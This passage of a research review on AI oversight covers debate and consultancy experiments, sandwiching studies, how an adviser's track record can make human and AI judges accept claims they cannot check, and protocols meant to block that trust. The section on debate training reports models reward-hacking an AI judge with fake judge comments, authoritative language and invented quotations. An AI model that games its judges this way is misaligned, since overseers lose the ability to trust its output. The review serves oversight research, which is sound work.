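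In open consultancy, the AI judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, where a second debater opposed the chosen answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. On the questions with a hidden article, open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy than open debate, because the adviser was so often right. An overseer who looked only at accuracy on those questions would therefore prefer open consultancy, even though it let more of the adviser's errors through.

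The judges in open consultancy had no way of knowing that their adviser was usually right, so a good record cannot explain why they agreed with it. Kenton and colleagues did not run new sessions for open consultancy. They selected the ordinary sessions in which the assigned answer happened to be the one Gemini would have chosen, and the judges had given their verdicts without knowing which sessions these were. Sandwiching experiments come closer to testing how people respond when they know that their adviser is mostly right.

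Judges also accepted wrong answers more often when Gemini would have chosen those answers itself. Kenton and colleagues think this is because an adviser makes its own mistakes on harder questions, while assigned wrong answers are spread across easy and hard ones. Experiments that assign the wrong answers may therefore underestimate how often judges accept an adviser's real errors.

### Judges with opinions of their own

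Overseers often have a view before any adviser speaks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either one consultant or two debaters and cited sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

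The figure for consultancy is stable, but the underlying rates of agreement with the consultant changed a lot. Rahman and colleagues' results for each type of session imply the following rates.

| | Judges who agreed beforehand | Judges who agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant was wrong | 39% | 63% |

Listening to a consultant raised judges' agreement by 22 points when the consultant was right and by 24 points when the consultant was wrong. The judges' sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, rising from about 0.6 to 0.7. They became more willing to accept what the consultant said, but not much better at telling when it was right. This happened after a single conversation, and a strong record could have a similar effect.

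Hearing an opponent argue the other side helped people with mainstream views keep correct beliefs. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among the sceptics, this rate did not clearly differ between the two procedures. Their accuracy rose after both, and debate's advantage was too small to rule out chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 human judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would have known well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. There was no hidden text for judges to ask about, and the debaters had no quotation checker. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a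 difference that could easily be chance.

The debate group's accuracy started at only 41.3%, which makes the size of its gain uncertain. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of each held the right general belief, and the consultancy group began near 50%. If unlucky guesses partly explain the debate group's lower start, some of its gain could have come from guessing again. Its final accuracy of 57.6% was still better than the consultancy group's, but it is less impressive than a 16-point rise suggests.

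Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to claims the debaters never discussed. For example, someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s, then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, on different questions. The result was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy was 49% to 67%.

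Carro and colleagues think the benefit carries over, because people were about as accurate on the new questions as others were on questions they had read about. But the confidence interval for the difference between those two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is consistent with both full carry-over and none. Even a clear result would not have shown that trust transfers, because the researchers wrote the claims so that the general belief made some specific ones more likely. For example, a reader who learns that supersonic airliners flew has a reason to expect that one crashed in commercial service, whatever they think of the debater who told them.

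AI judges gained less. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debaters and could become less accurate. Some AI judges did benefit when the researchers had instructed half the judges to hold false general beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

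### Checks that follow the proposer's lead

Those results show how often judges went wrong, but not what they did with the claims they could check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined this in programming problems and in ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it was limited by skill and effort rather than by hidden information.

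Their debates were also more natural than most. A model called the proposer wrote an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, only the proposer spoke. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they judge right answers and wrong answers.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5, judging puzzle answers by the stronger Opus 4.6, show what each speaker contributed.

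| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted, share of all verdicts | Right answers rejected, share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| The answer and the proposer's case for it | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| The answer and a full debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The proposer's case reduced the total error rate from 37.0% to 30.3%, but the judge accepted many more wrong answers. The explanation helped the judge recognise a correct rule but also made a wrong one look plausible. Adding the critic stopped the judge from accepting most of the extra wrong answers and kept the gain on right ones. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern.

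In debate, the critic produced a clear gain for only three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested. They then had Claude Opus read the judges' responses and record whether each judge had done any checking of its own. The next table covers the correct verdicts.

| Adviser and judge | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
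| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 99% | 98% | 7 to 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 88% | 91% | 14 points |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 100% | 100% | 16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 82% | 31% | 1 point |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 67% | 53% | 0 points |

In the last two pairs, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. It treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise, so adding an opponent gave it another opinion to defer to. The critics in these pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both problems occurred together, so the experiment can't show which made debate useless.

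When judges wrongly accepted a puzzle answer, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and gone through the proposer's own worked examples without testing whether the rule was right. This happened in 89% to 100% of these cases, depending on the models and the procedure, and Elasky and colleagues call it *frame inheritance*. In one case, a consultant claimed that the solution consisted of four copies of a pattern, some of them mirrored. The judge accepted the claim and ticked off the cells that the consultant had already checked, although another example in the puzzle would have shown that the claim was false.

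On code, at least 92% of the two weaker judges' wrong acceptances involved a shortcut, most often repeating the proposer's claims as if that were a check. In 35% to 70% of wrong acceptances across all the code pairs, the judge ran only the test cases that the proposer or critic had supplied.

Such checks can build a misleading record, as they did in a programming problem about trees. The program had to construct a tree from a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a requested total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, but the program refused only totals below three. A judge who saw only the program traced the three sample inputs and one easy case, found that all four worked, and approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge recalculated it, tried three nodes with a total of three, which neither debater had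 tested, and rejected the program.

The four successful tests were genuine, but they gave little evidence about how the program handled requests it should have refused. A judge who relies on them is like the employer in Glazer and Rubinstein's example who lets the worker choose which job to check. Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a record on checked claims misleading a judge about unchecked ones. It isn't quite leak, though, because the judge could have run the decisive test and didn't.

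Weak judges can fail even when a critic points to the right test. In another problem, the critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of results as if the program had a special case for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

One AI reviewer produced these accounts of what judges did. No human has checked its labels, and for code they cover only a sample of the transcripts. The differences between judges are large enough that they are probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit of a debate. Later rebuttals changed few verdicts in the three pairs where debate helped.

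### Training debaters to win

A critic that reports honestly whether an answer is right may stop doing so once training rewards it for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

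In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded according to how often the judge accepted it. Its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This happened because the solutions had become better at discouraging scrutiny. The judge did not change during training and had no history of the model's earlier successes, so it could not have grown complacent the way people do when they monitor a reliable machine. An experiment that measured only how much a judge checks could easily mistake the drop in scrutiny for an effect of the model's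 track record.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solutions did not deteriorate in the same way. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

The benefit depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, even with the word limit. Allowing the opponent a rebuttal made that judge more accurate.

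Training also made the critic's decision to object weaker evidence that a solution was wrong. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late training it rarely did. If a critic objects to everything, the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. A judge who checks that content can still benefit, but one who takes the critic's word will be worse off than with an untrained critic that sometimes agrees.

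Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with less encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues report that solutions became more accurate, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, a problem that got worse during training. The two experiments also differed in design. Wells and colleagues used easier problems and limited how long their model could reason. Kenton and colleagues think the limit was set because the model could already solve most of the problems. Neither experiment shows whether these differences account for the different results.

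### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an adviser's record, partly because of some of their best features. Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy to compare with debate, but it also prevents any consultant from earning a good record. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback, so their judges could not find out who had been right. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate to prevent one debate from affecting the next, but a study of trust transfer would need to measure that effect. In the work by Elasky and colleagues, the stronger models could solve about 60% to 74% of the problems alone, but judges received no tally of the models' past results.

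One extra stage before the main task would fill the gap. Each judge would hear an adviser answer 20 questions about stories the judge can read, and would see which answers were right. The experiment would randomly assign each judge an adviser who gets either 18 or 12 answers right. All the judges would then judge the same arguments about new stories they could not read.

Assigning the adviser wrong answers, as these experiments usually do, becomes an advantage in this second stage. The experimenter would tell every judge that the adviser now defends an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The earlier record then gives no evidence of whether the next answer is right, so if judges accept more false answers after the strong record, the increase is leak. The experimenter should also ask judges how often they expect the adviser to be right, since some may not believe the instructions.

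A debate version would give one debater the strong record and the other the weak one, and swap the records for half the judges. Leak would be how much more often judges choose a false answer when the debater with the better record defends it than when the other debater does. Comparing this figure with the one for consultancy would test whether having an opponent reduces leak. A further version could ask about events in the first stage and characters' motives in the second, because the checkable and uncheckable claims an overseer must judge often differ in kind.

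Such a study would need to be large. If judges accepted 40% of false answers after a weak record and 50% after a strong one, an experimenter would need about 385 verdicts on false answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that debate removed this 10-point difference would take about 760 such verdicts in each of four groups. Carro and colleagues had 507 verdicts from people across all their conditions but more than 75,000 from AI judges, so it would be easier to start with AI judges.

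The existing results don't settle what such a study would find. Opponents often gave capable judges something specific to check, and a judge who has just found an error has less reason to rely on a debater's track record. But the weaker judges treated what advisers said as testimony, and if they can't tell which of two debaters is right, they may side with the one who has been right before.

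## What sandwiching experiments show

Sandwiching experiments mostly use a model's own answers, which are usually right. People therefore have good reason to rely on the model, but they may rely on its wrong answers just as much as its right ones. In most consultancy and debate experiments, advisers are right only half the time because the experimenters assign their answers.

### Cotra's proposal

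In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) wrote that the language model GPT-3 could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, because it was trained on so much medical text. But it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

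Cotra proposed practising oversight through sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise the model and experts grade the result. For example, people who speak only English and have a dictionary might train a model to translate French, and bilingual people would grade the translations. Replying to a comment on the post, Cotra agreed that the experts should contribute nothing to the training. Otherwise the model could copy their answers, and the exercise would not test whether non-experts can supervise it.

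This design suits the study of trust transfer because an expert can know whether a claim is true even when the overseer can't check it. If a geneticist marked each of the four genetic claims in the heart-drug report true or false after the health official had decided which to believe, the marks would show which claims had misled the official.

Experts can't grade claims that nobody can check. Cotra argued that if a method lets people of varying skill supervise models in several fields, it has a good chance of still working once models become slightly better than the best experts. That depends on why the method works, because one that relies on overseers knowing things the model doesn't will stop working when the model learns them.

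### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, using a chat assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. They simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts.

The researchers hired ten people through a data-labelling company. Five answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection that runs from school subjects to professional qualifications. The other five answered questions about stories they had too little time to read. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too well without help (84% and 89%) to count as a non-expert.

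| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either the model or people alone. They also became much more confident, sometimes too confident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the four participants' combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

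Participants described how they tested the model. On exam questions, they asked for definitions and single facts before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them too early. They also asked whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. On story questions, they asked for quotations or searched the story for distinctive phrases the model had used, such as "radium gun".

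The participants also learned to rely on the model's facts but not on its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and they found it worse at interpreting stories than at reporting what happened in them. Such selective trust should limit how much trust earned on checkable claims spreads to uncheckable ones. But the researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not have. Even so, participants were on average only 0.7% more accurate in the second half of the questions than in the first.

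### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse results on exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were right less often. The story questions showed no such pattern.

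Questioning the model may not have done harm, since people probably talk longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong anyway. But the pattern is little evidence that cross-examination produced the gains. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gains may have come from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

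That rule can score well. If a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right on a share *m* of the others, then

*accuracy = k + (1 − k)m*

If the participants guessed at random among the four options whenever they did not know the answer, their unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. The model, asked each question directly, was also right 57.2% of the time. If it was equally accurate on the questions the participants did not know, using its answers for those questions would have given them a score of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% they scored with its help.

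The calculation shows that people could have scored about as well as they did without detecting any of the model's errors on the questions they did not know. The close match does not prove that they followed the rule, because the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard. If so, deferring would have scored less than 76%, and some of the questioning must have helped.

In this example, the person defers to the model on 57 of every 100 questions and accepts all of the roughly 24 wrong answers it gives on them. If a better model got 95% of those 57 questions right, the combined score would rise to about 97%, but the person would still accept every error. If a model gave wrong answers to exactly the questions this person could not answer, the person would accept all of those too.

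The rule's advantage over the model alone also shrinks as models improve. It comes entirely from questions the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and there are none of these once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on topics that few participants would know. The questions covered medicine or surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right 75% of the time. The researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time.

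In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answer.

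| The model's original answer | Number of cases | Participant ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 38% |

Participants avoided 72 of the model's 192 errors but rejected about 100 of its right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had not really caught an error. In 40, the participant had found contradictions in the model's responses or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

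In an exploratory analysis, reading arguments for both answers made people rely less on the model's original answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% for people who read them and 69% for the others. As with debate, an opposing argument seems to help most when the model is wrong, so it barely raises overall accuracy if the model is usually right.

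The second study gave people a better chance to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74%. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. Scores in that group had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and two of its members beat all 106 people in the main study. Among people who saw GPT-4's answers but no lists, the standard deviation was only 4 points. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored exactly 75%, so the narrow spread suggests that most people rarely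 departed from GPT-4's answers.

Online research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The same happened with later participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any claim in it.

One of the Lojban questions shows how that could happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I", and one suggested research question was whether this was correct. But both translations began with those words, so confirming their meaning gives some evidence that GPT-4 knows Lojban but doesn't otherwise help decide which translation is right. That depends on whether the verb means "cry" or "scream".

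If people treat such a check as support for the whole answer, they are extending trust from a claim they have checked to one they haven't. The researchers had participants record their screens and update their probabilities whenever they learned something that changed their view. Those recordings could show how often participants extended trust in this way, but the main results don't include a count. Some searches may also have turned up misleading evidence that would have persuaded people even if they hadn't seen GPT-4's answer first.

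### Answers with a missing fact

In an earlier experiment, *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), Goyal, Briakou and colleagues showed people a question, a Wikipedia passage and a program's answer, but deliberately left out a fact that people needed. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*, and the program answered Alicia Vikander. The passage showed that Vikander was in the film but not that she is Swedish.

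Each participant judged ten answers, three of which were wrong. Without the missing fact, participants accepted 61% of the wrong answers and 89% of the right ones. When a second passage supplied the fact, they accepted 47% of the wrong answers and about as many of the right ones as before, but they seemed to become more confident in the judgments they got wrong.

The 61% may include some trust transfer, since the first passage often supported part of the answer. Measuring it would have required a comparison group whose passage supported no part of the answer. One participant gave a different reason for feeling certain without enough information: "I think most of the time, AI made the right prediction". Goyal and colleagues did not vary how often the program was right, so they could not test how common such reasoning was.

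### Tests with stronger models

The gap between people and models has widened since 2022. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on story questions, science questions, tests of deception and other tasks. On a hard set of story questions, the model was right 80.6% of the time, while the majority answer from non-experts who could read the story was right 61.1% of the time.

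Across all the tasks, the model alone scored 68.9%. When the researchers replaced its answers with people's wherever the two sides' confidence suggested this would help, accuracy rose only to 69.3%. A perfect method of choosing between them would have reached about 78%, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

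Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. As the deferral rule would predict, most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions rather than catching errors.

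Sandwiching can also test whether people can get a model to do what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a model asked non-experts a series of simple questions about a website they wanted, then wrote the specification. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the specification met 55% of the user's requirements, up from 36% after ordinary conversation. Most of the users were simulated, and the study did not measure whether they accepted false claims. Users could, however, answer "don't know", which people usually can't do when they must accept or reject an answer.

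### Being told a record and checking one

People can defer to a model because they have been told it is accurate, or because they have seen it get things right. Recchia and colleagues' participants had only a general statement about the model's accuracy, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants could use the answer key to build a detailed record of the model's right and wrong answers. Neither study varied the model's accuracy, so neither can show how much deference the statement or the record caused.

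Telling people how accurate a machine is can affect their trust in ways that have little to do with what the figure means. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trying to detect deception trusted a machine more when told it was right 50% of the time than when told nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. Accuracy figures can also reduce reliance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, people expected the two weaker versions of an AI to be more accurate than they were, and relied on them less after learning their actual accuracy.

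Experience with a system can weaken the effect of its claimed accuracy on people's trust. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes earlier research in which people reported more trust in a system that claimed high accuracy, but the claim had less effect after the system proved less accurate in use.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI assistant was right. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much participants relied on the assistant after that. In the first two experiments, this last conversation was about the question they had felt least sure of.

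When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback to reveal it, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Participants went along with the assistant 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong.

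Even with feedback, most of the effect seems to have come from bad records. People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and their reliance fell when it proved wrong but grew little when it proved right. If overseers behave the same way, they may trust a system too much even without a good record, as long as nobody catches it making mistakes.

The 46-point gap between 67% and 21% does not measure leak, because participants had no reason to think that an assistant's accuracy would change in the fifth conversation. It was sensible to rely more on an assistant that had been right, but doing so could still lead them into error. In the first experiment, 24 people talked to an assistant that had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, and it persuaded them significantly more often than chance.

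Much of the deference in sandwiching experiments is also justified. The statement that Recchia and colleagues' model was right most of the time was true of the questions participants had to judge. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the model's record came from the same kind of exam or story question as the next one. In both experiments, people mostly failed to tell which answers were wrong, which is a different problem from trusting the model on questions its record doesn't cover. Trust could leak if the record came from questions people could check and the next question was of a kind they could not.

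### A sandwiching study that would measure leak

A study could separate these effects by building a model's track record on one kind of question and testing how that record influences people's judgments on another. Non-experts would first work through 20 questions they could settle themselves with a calculator or a short document. They would then judge the model's answers to 40 specialist questions in surgery and contract law, with no way to look anything up. Experts would have graded those 40 answers beforehand, but nobody would see the grades until the end.

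Random assignment would place each participant in one of five groups.

| Group | What happens in the first stage |
|---|---|
| Strong record, checked | The participant checks the model's 20 answers and finds 18 right |
| Weak record, checked | The participant checks the model's 20 answers and finds 12 right |
| Strong record, stated | The participant answers the questions alone, then reads that the model got 18 right |
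| Weak record, stated | The participant answers the questions alone, then reads that the model got 12 right |
| No record | The participant answers the questions alone and learns nothing about the model |

The researchers could take a large set of real answers from one model and choose which ones each group saw. They would tell everyone that they had chosen the first-stage questions to produce a set number of right answers, and that experts had found 75% of the model's specialist answers correct. The first-stage record would then give participants no further reason to trust the specialist answers.

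All participants would judge the model's answers to the same 40 specialist questions. Ten of the answers would be wrong, and these should be the model's own mistakes, not errors that the experimenters assigned. For each question, participants would first give their own answer and say how sure they were, so that the researchers could set aside questions that participants already knew how to answer. Participants would then accept or reject the model's answer, without learning whether they were right.

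The main outcome would be the share of wrong answers people accepted on questions whose answers they did not know. Leak would be that share in the group that checked a strong record, minus the share in the group that checked a weak one. The researchers would calculate leak the same way for the two groups that only read about the record. If leak were larger in the groups that did the checking, then personally checking some answers would itself make people trust the others too much.

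The group that sees no record would show whether a good record raises acceptance or a bad one lowers it. Jones and colleagues' results make the second a real possibility. The researchers should also count how many correct answers each group accepted.

A second version could test how far trust spreads between subjects. The first-stage questions would come from easy parts of surgery, and researchers would then compare how often participants accept wrong answers to hard surgical questions and to questions about contract law. If people extend trust mainly between similar tasks, as they did with household robots, the model's record should affect their answers more on the surgical questions. The researchers would then have to tell participants the model's accuracy in each field separately.

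The main comparison would be feasible. As in the consultancy study proposed earlier, detecting a 10-point rise in acceptance would take nearly 400 independent verdicts on wrong answers in each group. Verdicts from the same person are correlated, and if that correlation were 0.2 and each person judged ten wrong answers, each group would need about 110 people, or 550 in all. Excluding questions whose answers people already knew would raise that number somewhat. To show that checking produces more leak than reading a figure does, each of the four groups with a record would need about twice as many people.

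## Protocols that could block the transfer

Overseers can change how they work before such a study is done. Six protocols might limit how far a record on checkable claims influences verdicts on uncheckable ones, though none of the studies described here tested any of them for that purpose. Two of them, hiding the record and planting known errors, have support from experiments on related problems. Three others, accepting only what passes a check, checking at random and breaking claims into steps, rest mainly on mathematical theory. The sixth, keeping separate accuracy figures for different types of claim, is only a proposal.

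### Hiding the record

A track record can't influence a judge who doesn't know it. The health official could send the eight uncheckable claims to a colleague who hasn't seen the results of the twelve checks and doesn't know which system wrote the report. A stricter version gives each claim to a new judge, so that nobody forms an impression of the source while working through the report. This would also keep judges from checking less after a run of correct claims.

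The closest evidence comes from experiments on AI judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score sets of requirements for a story. The models had picked every set from one shared pool, so writing style could not affect the scores. Judges that didn't know who had picked a set showed no preference for their own choices, and possibly a slight preference for others'. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

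AI reviewers of scientific papers respond to something closer to a track record. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that they rated papers higher when the authors had long publication lists, and that strong credentials sometimes turned a rejection into an acceptance. In an experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers, *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that models could tell good papers from bad ones but still rated the same papers higher with the names of top male authors or elite institutions than with no names. However, a long publication list doesn't show that an author was right, and none of these experiments tested the effect of hiding a verified record of accuracy.

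Hiding the source from judges works better than telling them to ignore it. *Prestige over merit* reports that instructions to be fair often reduce bias only superficially. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer called the false error rate unverified, as instructed, but then usually checked nothing. Reading the judges' reasons doesn't reveal the bias either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's most, an ordinary person's next and a language model's least, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the label.

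A judge who sees each claim in isolation loses context and can't notice, for example, that one genetic claim contradicts another. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested an extreme version of this isolation, in which each participant saw only one step of an argument about a film review. Judging the steps separately exposed some of the invalid arguments, while participants who judged a whole claim without any argument did no better than chance. But Zhang and colleagues note that people's judgments of single steps varied widely and that the combined verdicts were unreliable.

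Hiding the record doesn't help a judge tell true claims from false ones, and it may not remove much trust. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an AI assistant before it had any record. The official's colleague might also rely heavily on the claims if he or she recognised that a machine had written them.

### Accepting only what passes a check

Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol that ignores a source's reputation. The overseer accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one. The proof of how well the protocol works allows for mistakes by the person checking.

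Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the overseer carries out correctly. Let *c* be a lower limit on the chance that the overseer does carry it out correctly. A false claim is certain to fail if the overseer makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

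*q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)*

The overseer starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by *q̄* after every passed check. To accept at most a share *δ* of false claims, the overseer accepts a claim only once the value reaches 1/*δ*, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds whatever strategy the AI uses, even if it adapts its answers to the questions.

True claims have a weaker guarantee. If the AI gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a* in each round, a true claim survives *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. Human mistakes both weaken the evidence from each passed check and make true claims more likely to fail.

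A conference schedule with 100 requirements shows how many checks may be needed. Suppose the organizer checks one requirement at random in each round and makes no mistake 90% of the time. Each pass adds so little evidence that the schedule must pass 332 checks to meet the 5% limit, or 1,663 if only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on suspicions. Going through the whole list once would be far quicker. Even at 332 checks, the guarantee for a sound schedule is worthless, because its chance of passing them all is 0.9 multiplied by itself 332 times, which is practically zero.

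The protocol works much better when each check is likely to expose an error. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers. The overseer can test the result by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an overseer who runs five such tests accepts a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct answer at least 91% of the time. These figures assume that a person carries out each test correctly about 99% of the time, which nobody has measured.

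For a claim the overseer cannot check, *q* is 1, so *q̄* is also 1 and passing a check does not change the evidence value. The twelve correct claims in the heart-drug report therefore add no evidence for the other eight. The official would accept the twelve and leave the eight undecided rather than call them false.

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the protocol with people, but they ran looser simulations in which one AI model questioned another and decided for itself when to accept an answer. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong answers and 101 of its 151 right ones without any change. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. On these, its acceptance no longer indicated that an answer was right, possibly because Haiku could not check the claims that mattered.

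A strict check can also reject a lot of sound work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automatic checker for AI-written papers certified only 23% of the numbers it examined, although many of the rest were properly supported. They recommend having a person check uncertified numbers instead of treating them as false.

### Random checks after the system has committed

Some claims can be checked, but checking them routinely would take too much time or money. An overseer can make the system commit to all its claims, then draw a few at random for an expert, a new experiment or a later event to settle. The overseer still reacts to a good record in the same way, but the record is now better evidence that the system is careful on claims that usually go unchecked, because a system that is careful only where the usual overseer can check risks being caught elsewhere.

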